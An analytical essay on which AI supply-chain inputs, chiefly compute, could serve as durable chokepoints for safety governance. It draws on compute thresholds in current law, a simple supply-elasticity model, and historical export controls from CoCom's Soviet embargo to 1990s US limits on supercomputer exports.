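# Which AI inputs can serve as durable chokepoints for safety governance

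## What makes an input a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain where a few actors can restrict or monitor something that everyone downstream needs. The supply chain of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from five inputs: computing power, electricity, data, skilled people and algorithms. A government that wants to slow AI development, or to hold developers to safety rules, has to ask which of these inputs it could restrict or monitor, and for how long. People subject to a control smuggle, look for other suppliers, and may in time learn to make the restricted input themselves. A control is durable only if it still works after years of such effort.

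### The five inputs

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Models learn from data during training. Algorithms, including the model's structure and training method, determine which operations the chips perform on the data. People write the algorithms, gather the data and keep the training run going. Electricity powers the chips and their cooling equipment.

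Training uses all five inputs together. The chips process the data, often many times over, while the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This takes a great deal of hardware in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts often use as a unit for comparing AI hardware. The cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling. Bigger training runs have reliably produced better models, which helps explain why the compute used in the largest runs doubled roughly every six months from 2010 until the paper was written.

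A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. One copy runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, too few for a regulator to find, though a company with a popular model still needs thousands to serve its users. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks, since no government could locate every copy and thieves might hold some of them. Their argument for governing inputs starts from this conclusion.

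### Why compute stands out

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs. It is detectable, because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and needs cooling, permits and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, few firms make it. When they wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines.

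| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the group's own judgement. They also leave out electricity, which the group treats mainly as a clue to where the data centres are.

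Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each layer of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of every supplier's percentage share, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, scores 8,100, about what a market would score if one supplier held 90 percent of it. Cloud computing and the use of finished models both score below 1,800, the threshold above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. The concentrated layers are therefore far upstream of the AI companies that regulators usually deal with.

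Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in compute as a chokepoint. Someone could put a data centre underground. Most large data centres also run ordinary workloads, so a satellite image does not reveal whether anyone is training a model inside. Detection gets harder still if developers learn to spread training over many small sites. Some specialised models could be dangerous while using little compute. They also warn that governing compute gives the people it restricts a reason to evade the controls or build a separate supply chain.

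### Laws that count compute

Legislators have so far relied mostly on compute being measurable. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more compute than that counts as having "high impact capabilities" and therefore as posing systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A developer can contest the label by showing from the model's abilities that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15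 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. A 2023 federal executive order required developers to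 report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European and Californian thresholds count only the compute used to make a model, not the compute used to run it.

None of these laws withholds a single chip. They use training compute as a yardstick for sorting developers, and they work only on developers whom a court can reach. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys the main policies that invoke hardware or compute controls and argues that they assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. A fixed line also falls behind as training runs grow. At one doubling every six months, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian lines amounts to about 20 months of growth. (Better algorithms push the other way, since they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute.)

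### Denial and oversight

Governments can use control of an input for denial, which means keeping it from a particular country or company, or for oversight, which means seeing what developers do and holding them to safety rules.

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new participant gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut adversaries off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect", or collect the information that passes through it, the "panopticon effect". The state also needs domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies can do both in financial messaging, so long as they agree, because banks around the world depend on the Belgian cooperative SWIFT. On the internet,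 the United States can oblige companies under its jurisdiction to hand over information, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodity markets, which have many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, from their theory. Whether the theory applies to an AI input therefore depends a good deal on how many real suppliers the input has.

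Denying access to AI inputs can also weaken oversight. A company that rents chips from a known cloud provider leaves records, but one that smuggles chips or buys them from a new domestic maker probably leaves none that a foreign regulator can read. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests how complete the records would need to be: governments could rule out covert, dangerous development if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that the chips were doing something else. That would hold only while developers keep using the same kinds of chip, and the report allows that they might not.

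### How control wears out

Controls erode in three ways. Circumvention means getting the controlled item anyway, through smuggling, front companies or rental abroad. Substitution means using a different item or method for the same job. Indigenous development means that the controlled country learns to make the item. Officials who administer export controls also worry about foreign availability, the ability to buy a comparable item from a supplier outside the control. An input with high foreign availability from the first day is a weak chokepoint.

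A small model from economics helps to show how much these things matter. Suppose buyers pay a price of 1 for a quantity of 1, and suppliers holding a share *s* of the market then refuse to sell. Two numbers determine what happens next. The demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by one percent. The supply elasticity, *n*, is the percentage by which the remaining suppliers raise their output for the same price rise. At a price P the remaining suppliers offer (1 − s) × P^n and buyers want P^(−e). Setting the two equal gives

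price = (1 − s)^(−1/(e + n))

use = (1 − s)^(e/(e + n))

Suppose a control removes 90 percent of supply (s = 0.9) and buyers find the input hard to give up (e = 0.5).

| Supply elasticity *n* of the remaining suppliers | Price, as a multiple of the old price | Use, as a share of the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 63% |

The rows assume the same government enforcement and differ only in how readily everyone else can expand production. Shortly after a control begins, *n* is likely to be small, since new factories take years to build. It grows later, as outside suppliers add capacity and the target's own industry learns. In this model, a control is durable to the extent that *n* rises slowly. Sastry and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as highly inelastic, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of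 dollars to develop, so the early rows are a reasonable starting point for compute.

Circumvention lowers *s* instead. If smuggling returns a tenth of the withheld supply to the buyers, *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and with *n* at 0.1 their use rises from 15 to 25 percent of the old level. Small differences in the original share matter for the same reason. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, stress that a country controlling 95 percent of an input has disproportionately more power than one controlling 85 percent. By the formula, with the same *e* and *n*, buyers keep 8 percent of their former use when the country controls 95 percent and 21 percent when it controls 85 percent.

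### When buyers can use something else

The model can make a control look more successful when buyers have found a substitute. If *e* rises to 2 while *n* stays at 0.1, use of the input falls to 11 percent, lower than before, but buyers are better off because a high *e* usually means they have found something else to use. Measuring the effect of substitution requires looking at what buyers can still produce.

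The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Below 1, the scarce input limits output; above 1, producers can replace it. For two equally weighted inputs *x* and *y*, the standard formula is

output = (½x^r + ½y^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If inputs *x* and *y* both start at 1 and *x* is cut to a tenth, output falls to 18 percent of its old level when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and to 43 percent when σ is 2. The gap widens once the producer responds by adding *y*. No amount of *y* can raise output above 20 percent of its old level when σ is 0.5, but about 2.8 times as much *y* restores output completely when σ is 2. If *x* is chips and *y* is researchers with better algorithms, much of the argument over chip controls depends on which case is closer to the truth.

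Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure the power of one country over another. When a dominant country withholds a share ω of the foreign supply of some input, the price of the whole basket of foreign varieties rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)). This has the same form as the price formula above, with σ − 1 in place of e + n. They set the elasticity σ at 1.78 for financial services and at 6 for everything else. At those values, losing 90 percent of foreign supply raises the price about 19-fold in finance and by nearly 60 percent elsewhere. They warn that such elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate, and the same caution applies to any such estimate for AI inputs.

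Clayton and colleagues' more important result for durability is that a government that expects coercion has a reason to subsidise a home alternative, even when the foreign product is better and cheaper. The alternative need not be very good. For a medium-sized economy, they argue, a rival supplier with a 10 percent share is enough to withstand much of the pressure. Russia began building its own payment system after the sanctions of 2014, and they think this helps explain why the much larger sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also found, from the earnings calls and analyst reports of large companies, that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls with more domestic research and development. So *n* depends partly on the control itself.

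In their model, the dominant country can therefore gain by credibly promising to limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network. If the result carries over to AI, which they do not test, oversight on mild and predictable terms should last longer than denying access. But a foreign developer may see inspection by a rival government as a threat in itself and try just as hard to escape it.

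Theory alone is not enough to estimate how fast any of this happens. That also requires studying particular controls, from the Cold War embargo on machine tools to the present limits on AI chips. For each control, the relevant questions are how long it delayed the target compared with what the target would have achieved without it, whether circumvention, substitution or indigenous development weakened it, and how much the controlling governments could still observe once denial began to fail.

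## The Western embargo on Soviet machine tools and computers, 1949–1994

For more than four decades the United States and its allies tried to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949 and closed in 1994. The Soviet Union stayed behind the West in computers and chips throughout that period, but the embargo is only one possible reason. Judging how well it worked requires separating its effect from that of the Soviet economy's own failings.

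### How CoCom worked

By the mid-1980s CoCom had fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven West European countries. Their representatives in Paris kept three lists, covering nuclear items, munitions and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Computers and machine tools were on the dual-use list. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), a product qualified for that list if its main use was in making or operating arms, if it contained unique know-how that would significantly help an arms programme, or if the Soviet bloc was short of it and unlikely to overcome the shortage. The shortage rule comes close to a test for a chokepoint, because it picked out goods that the bloc was unlikely to be able to make for itself soon.

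A member government needed an exception from the others before it could let a company sell a listed item, and any of them could block it. But each government could decide alone on items in the less sensitive half of the dual-use list. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union of items under the general embargo, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

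The embargo rested on a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty obliged members to follow CoCom's decisions, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. Each country enforced the lists through its own export laws, customs officers and police. CoCom's permanent staff numbered about a dozen and cost roughly $500,000 a year. Until 1976, CoCom had no computer system and no military advisers. In January 1982, it held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years.

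A member country could evade CoCom's controls by not seeking approval for an export. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. US officials first refused, then relented because a French company was already selling similar presses there. Investigators found that the French had never sought CoCom's approval. CoCom still turned the American company down, because France would not admit to the sales. Such cases reflected a standing disagreement in which Western Europe and Japan wanted shorter control lists than the United States did. They also had more to lose, as trade with the East made up 2 to 6 percent of the larger European countries' total trade, against 1.7 percent of US exports.

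### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers had designed their own computers since the late 1940s. The best known, the BESM-6, went into production in 1968 and could carry out about a million instructions per second. Factories made 355 of them over 19 years. Competing ministries built incompatible machines, with no common standards for disk drives, printers and other peripherals.

In 1966 Soviet economists proposed a single family of compatible computers. The planners decided to base it on IBM's System/360, announced two years earlier, although some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to build on a domestic design. Copying was attractive because every model in IBM's family could run the same programs, so a faithful copy could run software that others had already written. Engineers spent much of 1967 to 1972 taking IBM machines apart. They based their first copy on a System/360 model 40 that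 smugglers had brought in through Poland, and the next on a model from IBM's later System/370 line. The resulting series, called Ryad, stayed in production until 1998 and totaled more than 15,000 machines.

The government took the same approach to chips. In the early 1960s it had made Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, the centre of its microelectronics industry. By the 1980s US analysts could trace most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original. One microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers had worked the American part number into their own. Soviet chips still differed slightly from Western ones, with pins spaced at a tenth of a 25-millimetre "metric inch" instead of a tenth of the true 25.4-millimetre inch. This made them nearly impossible to sell outside the Soviet bloc and made the equipment for testing them more expensive.

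### The covert buying programme

The Soviet Union needed samples for copying and Western machines for mass production. The main public account of how it got them is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report names no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that his agency had written it.

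In one of two parallel Soviet programmes, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw all weapons development, asked designers in twelve ministries which Western documents and samples they wanted to study. It passed the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and East European spy services, and set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified.

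The Ministry of Foreign Trade, where intelligence officers held many posts, ran the other programme, which bought factory equipment in bulk. Its suppliers falsified licences, set up dummy companies and smuggled goods for a commission. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s they delivered more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. One year's deliveries in the early 1970s included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and ten aligners for positioning the circuit pattern on the silicon. One West German dealer worked through more than 75 firms. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which could have been used to design chips, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way.

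The analysts credited this equipment with most of the progress in Soviet chips. They estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. The Pentagon published the report while arguing for tighter controls, which is a reason for caution. But US intelligence agencies had reached a similar view in a 1983 estimate that was secret and so not meant to persuade the public. In the excerpts released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, the agencies call Western technology "a major factor" in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s.

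The 1985 analysts expected the gap to widen again because each copy would take longer. To copy the next generation of chips, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more complex manufacturing steps.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious breach of the embargo involved machine tools. Submarines can be detected partly by their propellers, which make noise as the blades change the water pressure and cut through the wake of the hull's fins. Smoother, more accurately shaped blades are quieter. According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union learned from John Walker, a spy who sold US Navy secrets, how well the Americans could track its submarines by this noise, and it sought better tools for making propellers.

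In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary 50.8 percent owned by the electronics company Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the sale. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the cutting heads, together with software for designing propellers.

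CoCom prohibited the export of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine sold tools with nine and later with five. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives these details:

| | Nine-axis machines | Five-axis machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 4 | 4 |
| Date of sale | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
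| What Toshiba Machine told the authorities | A two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad | Drilling machines |
| In place | Two by December 1983, the others later | All by late 1984 |

Each nine-axis machine stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller thirty feet across. All four went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install them, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines. Japan's trade ministry, which issued the export licence, never noticed that Toshiba Machine shipped a different model from the one licensed.

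Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said an employee of Wako Koeki had reported it to CoCom by letter at the end of 1985. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out themselves from a series of clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987. Toshiba then hired a New York law firm to investigate. The firm's report described disguised tools, stifled whistleblowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

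The Toshiba machines probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but no one has established by how much. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to regain its advantage. King's College London found claims of damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the figures are little more than guesses. Toshiba replied that Soviet yards already had French equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported that the French manufacturer did not rule out that one of the companies that merged to form it had made such a sale in the 1970s. A magazine article of the period in the CIA's files attributes the quieter submarines to more precisely made engines, sound-absorbing hull coatings and alterations that smoothed the flow of water past the hull. US officials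 first thought that the nine-axis tools cut submarine propellers. They later thought that the five-axis tools did, and that the larger nine-axis tools made propellers for aircraft carriers.

The penalties fell mostly on companies. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and banned C. Itoh's machine-tool exports to them for three months. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees. The company's president and three other executives resigned, as did the chairman and the president of Toshiba itself. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and promised to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies described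 Japanese controls as far more rigorous than ever before. CoCom had no power to impose these penalties, so national governments did, under heavy pressure from Washington, where senators called for restrictions on Toshiba's products.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

The Soviet lag is not a reliable measure of the embargo's success. CoCom began work in 1950, before the Soviet Union had a chip industry, and outlasted the country itself, so there is no period without controls for comparison. Soviet planners also chose to copy Western designs, and their economy was bad at turning inventions into products. Either of these could have produced a lag without the embargo.

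The case for the embargo starts with how often Soviet buyers failed. Each year they obtained only about a third of the items on their lists, and they often paid double the market price or more, according to *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study. The 1985 analysts thought the gap in microelectronics closed largely because smuggled equipment arrived. If they were right, a shortage of equipment had been holding Soviet industry back, as one would expect if the embargo had been working before the smugglers got organised.

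Other findings from the same analysts are harder to fit with this. They judged the Soviet Union weak in design, testing and, above all, engineering devices for mass production, but much stronger in basic science. They blamed its continuing dependence on the West on the Soviet system's poor incentives, inflexible bureaucracies, excessive secrecy and isolation from foreign work. Even with stolen technology, the Soviet military took about as long as before to bring an advanced weapon into service, although the weapons were better. The history of the BESM-6 computer is consistent with these findings. Engineers admired this domestic design, but the planned economy made fewer than twenty a year.

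Copying guaranteed some lag, because engineers could not start until the original existed. It is less clear that copying made the lag worse than a separate Soviet design would have. Soviet-bloc factories built about forty times as many Ryad computers as BESM-6s, though over a longer period and in several countries. A separate design might also have had less software and just as many production problems. Copying did make the industry dependent on Western samples and tools, and so more vulnerable to the embargo. The embargo in turn encouraged copying, since the Soviet bloc could not import Western computers on a large scale.

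These causes reinforced one another, so any percentage split of the lag between them would be arbitrary. Still, the planned economy seems to best explain why the lag lasted so long. In the supply model introduced earlier, the embargo removed supply, and Soviet industry's failure to expand its own production kept supply elasticity low for decades. A country with better factories could have replaced the missing machines sooner. CoCom's long life is therefore only weak evidence that a similar embargo would last as long against a more capable manufacturer.

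### What the embargo cost the West

The National Academies' 1987 study set out to weigh the controls' benefits against their costs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, a former Air Force chief of staff led the panel, and a former defence secretary was a member. The panel's consultants estimated that US controls had cost the economy $9.3 billion in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc for only $1.4 billion. The remaining $2 billion came in equal parts from paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits at foreign affiliates. The consultants also estimated knock-on losses of nearly 200,000 jobs and $17 billion of national product.

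Sales to friendly countries suffered most because Washington applied rules that its allies did not. It controlled 27 categories of goods that were not on CoCom's dual-use list, and it required foreign companies to get American permission before reselling American products. Some customers preferred to buy elsewhere. Of the 170 companies that answered the panel's survey, 52 percent reported losing sales primarily because of controls.

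The consultants compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country enforced the same rules. Their figure therefore measures the cost of being stricter than one's allies and excludes the cost of an embargo that everyone applied equally. The panel acknowledged that the assumptions were debatable and that the estimate did not account for how well the controls worked. It said it had not based its recommendations on the number.

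A change in the rules provided better evidence. In 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half of the controlled categories of analytic instruments, and eight months later it restored many of the controls. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, the panel's analysts found that exports rose to about 7 percent above what they would otherwise have been, then fell to 12 percent below. The episode covers one small industry over a short period, but it is a rare case in which the rules changed while most other things stayed roughly the same.

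Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the report and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The Multinational Monitor (1987) quoted his complaint that "commercial greed" and an indifferent Congress threatened six years of work. Some critics thought the $9.3 billion estimate too low. IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* puts the cumulative cost far higher, and argues that refusing a licence usually gives the business to a foreign competitor without keeping the product out of circulation.

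Supporters of the controls had their own figures. A 1985 study for the Defense Department examined export applications to the Soviet bloc, most of which officials had rejected, and picked out 79 involving important military technology. It estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years and forced the United States and its NATO allies to spend a similar amount in response. The panel objected that no one had checked whether the Soviet Union got the same technology some other way or could have used it. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a much larger Pentagon estimate of $20 billion to $50 billion a year in extra Western defence costs. The panel found a figure of that size in the Defense Department's study but nothing in the study's text to support it.

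The two sides' totals measure different things, so they don't settle the argument, but they do show where the balance of costs and benefits was worst. Ninety percent of US licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries, and two-thirds were for goods that any CoCom member could ship to China without CoCom's prior approval. The panel thought the benefits probably came from a narrow range of products.

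### From CoCom to Wassenaar

With the Cold War over, CoCom's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. Most of them kept its restrictions in their national rules until 1996, when they and several former opponents, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, now 42 states, agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself what to export and to whom, whereas any CoCom member could veto another's sale. The United States set its own limits on exports of fast computers in the 1990s, and the governments that now restrict sales of lithography machines to China agreed to do so outside Wassenaar.

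How long CoCom delayed the Soviet Union can only be estimated roughly. The best clue is how much time Soviet projects saved when they obtained Western technology despite the embargo. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Western documents and equipment shortened advanced research projects by up to two years and early-stage projects by up to five. Two to five years is therefore a fair guess at the most that a single project was delayed by having to do without them, presuming the delay was about as long as the time saved. Even that may be too high, since Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings.

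Circumvention weakened the embargo far more than substitution or indigenous development did. About 70 percent of the Western items that Soviet collectors targeted and obtained were under some form of security control in both 1976–80 and 1981–85, even though Western governments had tightened enforcement in between. Controlled goods therefore kept getting through, but this does not prove that tightening enforcement was useless, because the figure leaves out any items that enforcement kept from the collectors.

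CoCom was also poor at oversight. Western governments learned a good deal about their own exporters from licensing, but very little about what Soviet factories did with the goods. Exporters in the United States filed more than 122,000 individual applications in fiscal year 1985. One US customs officer abroad told the panel that his staff spent most of their time "chasing after PCs". Much of what the West knew about the Soviet buying programme came from espionage, including a set of Soviet documents that French intelligence had obtained. Two of Toshiba's largest milling machines had been in place in Leningrad for about two years before Western officials found out.

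## US export limits on fast computers and encryption in the 1990s

While CoCom was winding down, the United States still restricted exports of fast computers and encryption, two products in which American companies led the world. Fast computers could help a foreign government design weapons, and encryption could hide its messages from American intelligence agencies. Between the early 1990s and 2002, the United States greatly loosened both controls. It loosened the computer limits because ordinary chips became as fast as old supercomputers, and the encryption limits mostly because foreigners could copy the software or write their own.

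### Counting operations per second

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted this requirement for early personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT, because factories around the world were making millions of them and nobody could track them. The US continued to control supercomputers with Japan, the other main producer. From 1984 the two governments coordinated their sales of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold.

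The export limits were based on a computer's composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated it from the hardware alone: how fast each processing element worked, how many bits it handled at once and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. A licensing officer could check the figure without running a program. But *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, pointed out that two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness. The rating ignored memory size, for example, and there was no way to calculate it for a network of computers.

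In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried American officials.

| Tier | Examples | Rule in January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes |
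| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost total ban |

Successive administrations then kept raising the limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the changes for Congress, and *High Performance Computers* (Commerce Department, 2002) gives the department's own figures for 2000 and 2001.

| Date | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 2 (MTOPS) |
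|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | No limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | No limit |

Between 1991 and 2002, the US limit on the speed of computers exported to countries like China and Russia rose nearly a thousandfold, an average of one doubling about every 13 months. Five of the seven increases came after mid-1999.

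### Ordinary chips and linked machines

Chips for home and office computers drove most of the later increases. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), collected chipmakers' estimates of their chips' speeds. An AMD Athlon reached 2,130 MTOPS and a Motorola G4 reached 2,469, so either chip alone exceeded the limit for a Chinese military buyer. A server with eight Intel Xeon chips reached 8,983, above the civilian limit of 7,000. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

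Buyers could also link many small machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of limits ineffective for this reason. Engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, while the limit on a single machine for China or Russia was 28,000. The Commerce Department had put one Indian computer centre on a list of buyers suspected of helping weapons programmes, but the centre still advertised such a design.

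A cluster of workstations can replace a supercomputer for some problems but not others, a difference that a single speed rating cannot capture. Goodman and colleagues found that the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse, in speed and delay, than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters therefore do well on problems that split into independent parts, such as image analysis, and badly on those that require processors to keep exchanging results, such as weather prediction. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The government never settled how much these limitations mattered. In October 2001, Defense Department analysts concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone machine, but the following year the State Department defended higher limits by arguing that clusters had made control impossible.

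### Was any speed still worth controlling?

Goodman and colleagues reasoned that a speed limit made sense only if some important military work needed a fast computer, some country of concern was capable of doing that work, and officials could keep that country from getting the computer. They then looked for a range of speeds that met these conditions.

The study based the bottom of the range on which machines officials could no longer track. Small machines are easier to move than those that need liquid cooling. Manufacturers lose track of a model when dealers handle the sales, when a second-hand market develops, or when customers can add processors without calling an engineer. By these tests, the fastest uncontrollable machines in 1995 ran at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They included a Silicon Graphics server that a customer could buy in a small version, below the limit, and later fill with processors.

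For the top of the range, Goodman and colleagues asked military engineers for the slowest computer on which each job was still practical. One group of jobs, including radar processing and the design of underwater sensors, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including battlefield weather forecasts, at about 10,000. The speed a given job requires tends to fall as programmers improve their methods, while the speed of uncontrollable machines keeps rising. Those machines will eventually be able to do every existing job, so the control stays worthwhile only if new, more demanding jobs appear. Goodman and colleagues expected the bottom of the range to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000.

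The administration set the civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS and the military limit at 2,000, although its own study had called machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable. Officials could not explain the lower figure to GAO. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim about uncontrollable machines. The study put the point at which a manufacturer loses track of its products anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. It also did not examine what China or Russia could do with the computers, although the departments had asked for that. The study's lead author replied that the government had never collected the data.

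The case for the controls was strongest for nuclear weapons. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that fast computers would help China's programme most, particularly under a test ban, because a country with good data from past tests can use simulation in place of new ones. India and Pakistan had just gained such data. A country starting from nothing would gain little, since a personal computer is enough to design a crude bomb. The same year, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name a military use that was important, within the reach of a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that officials could control.

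### The argument from foreign availability

Computer companies argued that if American firms did not sell, foreign firms would. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a foreign product counted as available only if it was free of restrictions, and plentiful and good enough to make the American control ineffective.

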